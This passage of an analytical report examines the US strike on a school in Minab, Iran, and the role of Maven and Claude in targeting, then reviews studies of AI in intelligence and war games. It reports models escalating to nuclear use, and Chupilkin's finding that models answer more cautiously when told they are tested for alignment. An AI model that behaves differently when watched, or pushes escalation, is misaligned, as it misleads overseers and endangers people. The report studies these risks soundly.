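|---|---|---|
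| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| To 5 March | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| To 11 March | 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The first two counts come from Bloomberg Government, the third from the Washington Post, and the last from the White House via the Arms Control Association. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after one month, which would raise the average slightly. O'Connor also cites an Axios report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

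The opening day, with 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, was about three times as intense as the average. But staff could have reviewed most of that day's fixed targets long before, so the strike count doesn't show that they had only 24 hours to check them all. The relevant period for a building in Minab was the weeks of preparation, when planners added hundreds of locations to the target list.

The counts also don't show how many targets Maven found. The United States had been drawing up targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, and two people familiar with the planning told the Post that many locations came from Israeli intelligence. A news report that AI "selected" a thousand sites could describe either a system that found new targets or one that ranked an existing list.

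Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, was part of the American version of Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising relevant documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude within Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That number matches the count of targets hit, so targets suggested may have been confused with targets hit. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration was already replacing Claude after a dispute over those limits.

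No published account shows that Claude handled the Minab record. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that some pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local children, many from the Baluch minority.

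The change from base to school was visible from above for about a decade.

| Date | What the images or records show |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall separates the building, which gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An American analyst records that the site has changed |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the base |
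| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the schoolyard |

Some of these details come from the Washington Post's analysis of satellite images and others from CNN's reporting, which Yuan (2026) relayed for the Chinese state news agency in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. A journalist cited by Gizmodo said that murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

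The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 entered it in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. People reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the record. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

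Each location in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for Minab this was probably either Central Command's own intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. Gizmodo reports that the New York Times found the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed it to Central Command. Accounts differ on what the label was. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether the military had confused the school with the depot.

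The age of the images affects what a reviewer could have seen. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, while Yuan describes some of the target information, including the school's, as ten years out of date. An image from before the wall went up would have been almost useless as a warning, but one from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. If the Times is right about the date, age was only part of the problem, because somebody looked at an image that contained the evidence and either missed it or never compared the image with an older one.

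### The checks before the strike

In principle, the targeting staff, the lawyers and the approving commander, usually a three-star officer, all had a chance to catch the mistake. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target.

Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for a commander planning strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review targets before the war, but it is not clear whether anyone asked for formal vetting of this target. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

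Albergotti's sources say reviewers check the target list once more in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally send the target to be examined with computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The tool best suited to spotting a new wall is therefore used only after a person has noticed something odd. Reviewers who had one old picture and a matching label would have had no reason to request a comparison. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every fixed target and have people review those that had changed.

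CNN's sources focused more on what commanders knew than on what reviewers could see. According to Yuan's summary, both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that directly threatened American forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were left unchanged. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for what two sources called "expediency".

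Starting with the launchers was sensible because a launcher can move and can kill people the same afternoon. Attacking the targets whose information had not been refreshed was questionable, since the buildings at Minab could not move. Boats and crews disperse once a war begins, which might justify striking a naval base on the first morning, but it does not explain why nobody spent a few minutes getting a current picture of the base. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about 21 analysts working one 12-hour shift.

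The warnings may have been less useful to junior staff than they sound. A notice that applies to the whole Iranian list doesn't help an analyst tell a school from a missile depot, and analysts who see it on every record soon have no reason to read it. A note on a single record, such as "last image reviewed: 2016", would show them where to look.

### The strike and the dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff started calling parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but one father told the Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. He heard two more blasts within ten seconds. Video showed a missile striking a building near the school, and eight munitions experts identified it as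 a Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them.

An Associated Press analysis of satellite images found that at least five buildings in the compound were hit. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack next door. This supports the view that the target record was wrong and the missile accurate, but it doesn't mean that the planners knew they were aiming at a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the White House rejected.

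The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, as reported by the Associated Press. The group spent months checking names and identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed in total and another 95 to 111 injured. The UN mission also reported 157 dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the city's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, including 120 children.

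Higher figures have come from Iranian state media. In March, the Post cited them in reporting at least 175 dead, and CNN later reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Other reports give 168 as the total for children and adults together, so the 182 figure may come from a misreading. Iran restricted reporting from the site and used the deaths in its propaganda, but the independent counts are close to the lower official ones.

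### Five explanations

Accounts of the cause have changed as more people have talked. In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Much of what the sources said concerned how target reviews normally work. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more information than a human team and a simple internet search might have prevented the mistake.

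That argument confuses what some software could do with what Maven did. A program that searched the web for every building on the list might well have found the school, but nobody has reported that the military ran one. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that cited people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in the recommendations.

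Both accounts can be true. People left a false entry in the database, Maven passed it on with a priority attached, and other people accepted it.

| Reported failure | Could it have happened without Maven? | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts missed the change or did not record it | Yes | Comparing a current image with an old one |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Yes | Searching every database for the site |
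| Commanders bypassed notices that records were out of date | Yes | Holding back targets that nobody had refreshed |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | No | Checking the date and source of the record |
| No civilian-harm specialist examined the site | Yes | A separate search for civilians nearby |

Four of the five could have happened with paper folders, which is a strong reason not to explain Minab only as an AI error. Lawfare similarly argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI in it. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

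Maven may still have contributed to the strike by making the target list longer. Bloomberg reported that it cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Without it, staff might have prepared only a few hundred strikes for the first day and left the Minab building for later if it was a low priority. Someone might then have looked at a newer image, or the military might have struck the building on day three based on the same outdated record. There is no way to know without seeing where the site ranked and how many targets staff could have prepared without Maven.

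Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is plausible if "at fault" means that Maven altered the record or calculated something wrongly, since the system may have accurately reproduced what was in the military's database. But the platform turned a neglected entry into a ranked recommendation with exact coordinates, and a designer can choose whether to show the age of the evidence beside the rank. The company that builds the display and the officials who ordered it both have some responsibility for that choice, even if the company has none for the database. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

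### The warning that did not appear

Bloomberg's account describes a commission error in its simplest reading. Maven recommended a school as a military target and people acted on the recommendation.

It may also describe an omission error, which is the more useful interpretation. Maven's ranking could have been reasonable for the facility described in the record, but the staff needed an alert that the description might no longer be true. If they saw no such alert in Maven and took this to mean that the record was current, they relied on Maven for a check it wasn't performing. The flight-simulator students made the same mistake when they missed events that their aid failed to announce.

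An officer who worries only about commission errors might correctly judge that a naval base in Minab is a sensible target without asking when anyone had last looked at the site, a question that an officer alert to omission errors would ask.

CNN's reporting complicates this. If the databases carried notices that the records needed updating, the people who read them were alerted and chose to accept the risk. More scepticism about AI would not have prevented that choice. Both accounts could be true if they concern different people. Senior commanders may have known that the Iranian records were generally out of date, while staff further down saw a list in Maven with no such warning. Or everyone may have been able to see the notices, in which case an omission error largely does not explain what happened and pressure from above is the better explanation, as it was for much of the testimony from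 Gaza.

Screen recordings would help decide between these explanations by showing whether the notices from MIDB and MARS carried over into Maven, and whether the staff who handled the Minab record opened anything else before passing it on. For now, "over-reliance on AI" describes at most part of what happened. It is also a convenient explanation for a command whose leaders had reportedly been told that the records were out of date. Bloomberg's sources were close to the review, but they may have had their own reasons for stressing one cause over another.

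### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had recently dismantled much of the work meant to catch this kind of error. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

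Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts there stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

The record was wrong before the cuts. The wall went up about a decade before the strike, the analyst's note dates from 2019, and Bryant himself said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. The protection programme existed for about three years without anyone correcting this entry. The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in the final weeks before the strike. Specialists whose only job is to look for civilians have more reason to check a street map or a recent image than a targeting analyst under orders to produce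 targets.

Ten specialists could not have studied the whole list either, but they wouldn't have needed to. They would probably have examined a site like this one early, because it was a Revolutionary Guard compound in the middle of a city and its record had been untouched for years. It is a fairly safe guess that they would have found the school, since journalists found it within days.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The two remarks are somewhat in tension, because a command with too few trained analysts may be unable to verify everything it wants to strike, although it can still choose to strike fewer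 targets.

### What remains unpublished

According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. The New York Times reported on 11 March, in an article carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. People briefed on the inquiry said they did not yet know why the military had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it.

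An officer from outside Central Command then ran a fuller investigation and submitted a report in April. According to Shalev, Cooper said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Central Command kept the report. An American official told CNN that the findings needed more examination because the failures went back years and had several layers.

The military also never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. One source suspected another motive, since the same kind of assessment had embarrassed the White House a year earlier by contradicting its claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Officers who were still choosing targets in Iran had no access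 to the interviews with those involved, though they might have learned from them.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing, according to O'Connor. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, but no serious account disputes it.

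Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Outsiders can't judge whether those changes address the cause because they don't know who approved the school as a target, whether anyone requested vetting, or what was on the screen when the staff accepted Maven's recommendation.

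## Intelligence assessment and advice to leaders in simulated crises

The military's record for Minab was wrong about a building, and a recent photograph would have exposed the mistake. Intelligence agencies also have to judge intentions that a photograph can't show, such as whether an army near a border is exercising or preparing to invade. A government that accepts a wrong judgement may mobilise or go to war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a set of articles on the use of AI in such decisions. Much of the experimental evidence comes from games in which language models play the leaders, so it doesn't show how a human leader would respond to a model's advice.

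### Machine-written intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery for the American government, circulates some reports that no person has written or edited. Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in June 2025 that a standard border marks these products as "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, the label also shows whether the software interpreted the image or only sent out the result. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions.

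The label is a sensible measure, but it helps only if somebody can answer those questions. If no analyst has looked at the image before the president's office calls, an analyst has to start from the beginning. Whitworth accepted that a human may need to double-check the model for warning and targeting. The amount to check is growing. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) reported a nearly eightfold increase in key publication rates over three years, though this measures output, not accuracy.

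The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including data processing and translation (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). In April 2026 the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as the work of AI alone. Defense One doesn't give the report's subject or say whether anyone checked it before release. Ellis expects all the agency's analysis platforms to have AI "coworkers" within two years. These would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards.

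Ellis said that these tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but having them draft key judgments seems to contradict that. Key judgments are the few sentences at the top of an assessment that state its conclusions, and a busy minister may read nothing else. An analyst editing a fluent draft may not notice the choice between "will probably attack" and "could attack", which they would have to make if they wrote the judgment themselves. Unlike the West Point cadets, an analyst who edits a draft sees the machine's answer first.

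CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) promised in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology, and said that only people can decide which path to follow. How much people decide will depend partly on how much of each draft they rewrite.

Other tools combine assessment with advice. Wood and colleagues describe how users of Palantir's MetaConstellation can set automatic alerts and question the system in plain English. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco envisage software that shows a regional commander an adversary's unusual behaviour, assesses the risk and suggests how to deter it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for deterrent options. If the model's assessment of the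 movements is wrong, its options will address a threat that doesn't exist but may still look well reasoned.

### Why wrong assessments last

Intelligence assessments are harder to check than strikes, because analysts can at least photograph the damage from a strike. Suppose an agency receives an assessment that an army will probably invade in the spring, but no invasion comes. The assessment may have been wrong, or the other side may have deterred the invasion by reinforcing its border. The agency can learn very little from one such case. It would need well over a hundred judgments with known outcomes to distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, and invasions are too rare to provide that many.

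Reviews can also come very late. The CIA (2026) announced in February that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports, after a presidential advisory board had examined hundreds from the past decade. The agency said the reports suffered from poor analysis and political bias. The decision was politically charged, so the number does not measure factual error, but the case shows that a report can stand for years before anyone withdraws it.

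Caveats disappear when one product feeds another. Suppose software translates an intercepted call in which a general tells a brigade to get ready for what could be heard as either "the exercise" or "the operation". The program chooses "operation" and gives it a score of 55%. A second program summarises the call as an order to prepare for an operation, and a third drafts the key judgment that the army is preparing to attack. The analyst who receives the draft doesn't see the 55% score. Human staffs lose caveats too, as happened with the 2019 note about Minab, but an analyst can ask a human translator how sure they were.

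Several reports may also rest on one machine output. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10%, then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one isn't. The chance rises to about 31%. Three such reports would raise it to about 88% if they were independent. If all three repeat the same faulty translation, the right figure is still 31%, and an analyst who can't see the common source will be far too confident. Agencies had this problem with human informants long before language models, but software makes it worse because one error can spread through fifty reports before anyone reads them.

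Missing information is harder still to notice. In NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion hosted by a University of Virginia institute, the arms-control scholar Rebecca Hersman warns that models tend not to reveal gaps in their information. A careful analyst reporting on a closed country might write that the agency has no information about the leader's health. If a model fills that gap with a plausible sentence, the reader has no sign that anything is missing. Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official on the same panel, was more hopeful and thought AI could help analysts set confidence levels if experts integrated it properly.

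Hersman also suggested that leaders who find intelligence reports opaque might turn to their own chatbots. An agency could then play no part in the advice the leader receives, even if its labels and reviewers are excellent.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the Middle East war as it unfolded, using only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics among several actors. If that pattern holds, they are better at estimating how long a country's fuel will last than at judging what its government intends. Judgments about intentions also take the longest to check against events.

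Few published experiments have tested working intelligence analysts, so we know little about how often they catch such errors. The cadets and trainee officers in the earlier experiments judged one picture or video clip at a time, which is very different from assessing a month of conflicting reports.

### Do language models escalate?

The best-known test appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear strikes. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. All five date from 2023 and are long superseded.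 Each model was run ten times from each starting point, for a total of 150 simulations.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario, or slightly more than once per simulation. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 nuclear actions per simulation, and its justification for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All the models built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

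Rivera and colleagues also gave each country an escalation score, which counts −2 for a de-escalatory act, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear act. The score is a sum, so it rises with the number of actions as well as their severity. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 committed no violence and Llama-2-Chat committed about six violent acts per simulation. GPT-4 had simply taken roughly three times as many actions. The counts of violent and nuclear acts are therefore safer evidence than the scores. (The paper also says that GPT-3.5's score rose by 256%, but an increase from 10.15 to 26.02 is 156%.)

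*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1.

Escalation by a model matters less if human leaders would have escalated too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three now-obsolete OpenAI models with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. Humans and models played separately, and each model configuration played 80 simulated games. The players advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

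GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the new weapon for automated targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first. The differences in the second move followed no clear pattern. Later papers sometimes cite this study as showing that models are simply more aggressive than experts, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

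Two of its other findings bear more directly on advice. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation, possibly because protecting American lives came first on the list. When Lamparth and colleagues asked a model to simulate a discussion among advisers, it made almost no difference whether the advisers were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". The researchers describe the discussions as having a "farcical harmony". A leader who asks such a model to argue several sides of a question may get the same opinion from every simulated adviser.

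### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended.

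| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides played, including games against itself | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
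| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The game sometimes simulated accidents by replacing a move with a more violent one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen a move close to the top of the scale each time. Gemini chose its full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a token gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The design of the game may partly explain it. Every contest ended with a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that a country that backed down would lose its allies, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede. But real leaders hear the same warning, and an adviser that never proposes a concession would be a poor one for a president who needed a way out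 of a crisis.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict Payne's. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which also builds decision systems for the American government. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

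The results conflict partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games, still well short of the 64% to 86% in the table. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, whereas Jensen's models answered a single question and their answers had no consequences. Neither figure predicts what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

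### Deadlines, repeated questions and tests

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons while playing one of its six sides. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games against the others and used tactical nuclear weapons while playing all eight sides. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the change may come from the scenarios. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to test an AI adviser in exercises without time pressure, because a model that recommends restraint in those exercises could recommend escalation when a president has an hour to decide.

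The same model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Two staff officers could therefore get very different advice from the same model on the same question, and a leader who saw only one answer would not know about the other. Consistency doesn't prove good judgment, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and chose no escalation most often, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

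The share of nuclear threats and strikes depended more on which country the model advised than on added sentences about threats to the state's survival. Across all models, the share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But American planners might well ask a model to play North Korea in an exercise, and before they treat its moves as intelligence, they should know that it leans towards nuclear threats in that role.

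Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) casts doubt on tests of this kind. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The scenarios varied in the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding it cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

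The models' apparent reasons changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

The sentence mentions human values, and a model may have read that as an instruction to respect them, so the experiment doesn't show that any model was hiding its true preferences. But it shows that a good score on an announced safety test may not predict how a model will behave in a headquarters, where users don't mention human values before asking a question.

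### Would a leader follow the advice?

All these studies measure what models choose. To see what is missing, let h be the share of crises in which a leader would make a nuclear threat unaided, m the share in which a model would recommend one, and f the share in which the leader simply adopts the model's recommendation. With the adviser, the share of crises with a nuclear threat is

(1 − f) × h + f × m.

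Suppose h is 5% and m is 20%. The result is 5% if the leader ignores the model, 10% if the leader adopts its advice a third of the time, and 20% if the leader always adopts it. The war games give rough estimates of m, but they don't measure f, how often the leader adopts the advice.

The formula also assumes that leaders accept forceful advice as readily as cautious advice, which may be false. A leader might never make a threat on the model's suggestion but drop any threat the model advises against. If the leader alone would make threats in 5% of crises and the model independently recommended them in 20%, the leader would end up making threats in only 1%. A hawkish model can therefore make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how people use it.

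Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may come to depend on such advice and carry it out with minimal deliberation. This fear is reasonable, but their simulations did not test it because they included no human leaders. Jensen and colleagues leave the interaction between people and models to future research.

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which American national-security experts made decisions in a crisis between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. This agrees with the later experiments on Israeli personnel.

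This evidence is less reassuring about real crises. The experts knew that AI had done the analysis, but a minister who reads an assessment edited from a machine's draft may not. Holding back is also the wrong choice if the machine is right that an attack is coming. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so these experts had no experience of asking a chatbot for advice and getting a persuasive answer.

In the second experiment, experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. A leader who never consults an AI model may therefore still escalate because a rival's weapon used AI.

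Half of Lamparth's human teams learned that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and half that it was less accurate, but this made no detectable difference to the rules they recommended. Experts may also ignore the stated accuracy of an AI adviser, in which case they would trust a bad one as much as a good one. But people may treat an adviser differently from a weapon, and 48 teams are too few to rule out an effect. For example, if 2 of 24 teams in one group and 6 of 24 in the other had chosen to fire, the difference could easily have been chance.

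A better experiment would give expert teams the same crisis and randomly assign them a cautious adviser, a forceful adviser or none. This would show how much each adviser changed the teams' decisions, and whether a deadline increased the effect. The experiment would need many more than 48 teams, and recruiting that many national-security experts is slow and expensive. Games between models cost far less to run, which may be why they are so common.

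Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, used an imagined crisis over Taiwan, rather than data, to consider the effects of an AI adviser on the president's National Security Council. They expected AI to affect how quickly officials make decisions and how they see events. They also expected it to affect groupthink, which it could strengthen or weaken, as it could in a targeting team.

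### Time to decide in nuclear warning

Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but those statements do not necessarily cover the software that prepares the warning. Governments publish little about how much of this work machine-learning systems already do. The debate about whether AI will give leaders more or less time to decide therefore rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

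AI could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose missiles will land 20 minutes after satellites detect them. If staff need 8 minutes to confirm the attack and brief the president, 12 minutes remain for the decision. Software that cuts the staff work to 3 minutes would leave 17. AI may help even more before any launch. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's Maven models direct analysts to abnormal activity in near real time. If such a model detects mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, leaders may have days to telephone the other side.

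But organisations don't always use the time they save to think. If the president's briefing is ready after 3 minutes, commanders may ask for an order after 10, so that the bombers can get further from their bases. Rivals will speed up too, because neither side will want to be slower. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that states will adopt AI to gain a decision-making advantage over one another. Payne cites the scholar James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

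Earlier warning can also create new pressure. A country that knows its launchers are easy to track may fear losing them and feel it has to use them sooner. If the other side raises its own alert on Monday in response to the movement, the first country's software will detect that too and may report it as preparation for an attack. Each side would then have three days' more warning, but its own precautions would have helped cause the crisis.

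False alarms complicate the trade-off further. Suppose a more sensitive program would give leaders five extra minutes in a real attack but raise ten false alarms a year instead of one. If each false alarm carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken retaliation, the chance of at least one in a century would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a program can't be judged only by the minutes it gains in a real attack. Faster software would also have to let officers check a warning against the sensors, as they did at NORAD.

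AI can also slow leaders down. In the Taiwan scenario, a fake video shows the arrest of the island's president. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that public anger and uncertainty about what is real would probably slow decisions in Washington. Leaders would need more time without necessarily having more. In a naval standoff that lasts for weeks, an extra day spent checking a video may prevent a war. If missiles were already in the air, resolving the same doubt would use up minutes that the faster software had saved.

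## Training, interface design, procedures and rules meant to keep the check real

Extra time in a crisis helps only if the reviewer has something to check and a reason to check it. Psychologists, designers and lawyers have proposed many ways to provide both. Most tests of them were done in laboratories or in other fields, such as aviation, airport security and cancer screening. Hardly anyone has published a trial in a working targeting headquarters, so estimates of how well they would work there are partly guesses.

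### Training on the machine's mistakes

Warning people that automation can fail does little by itself. The flight-simulator students were warned and still obeyed most of the false prompts. In the later experiment with two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues gave some participants fuller training about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. A trained person may remember to question a recommendation when it appears on the screen, but has no such cue when an alert is missing.

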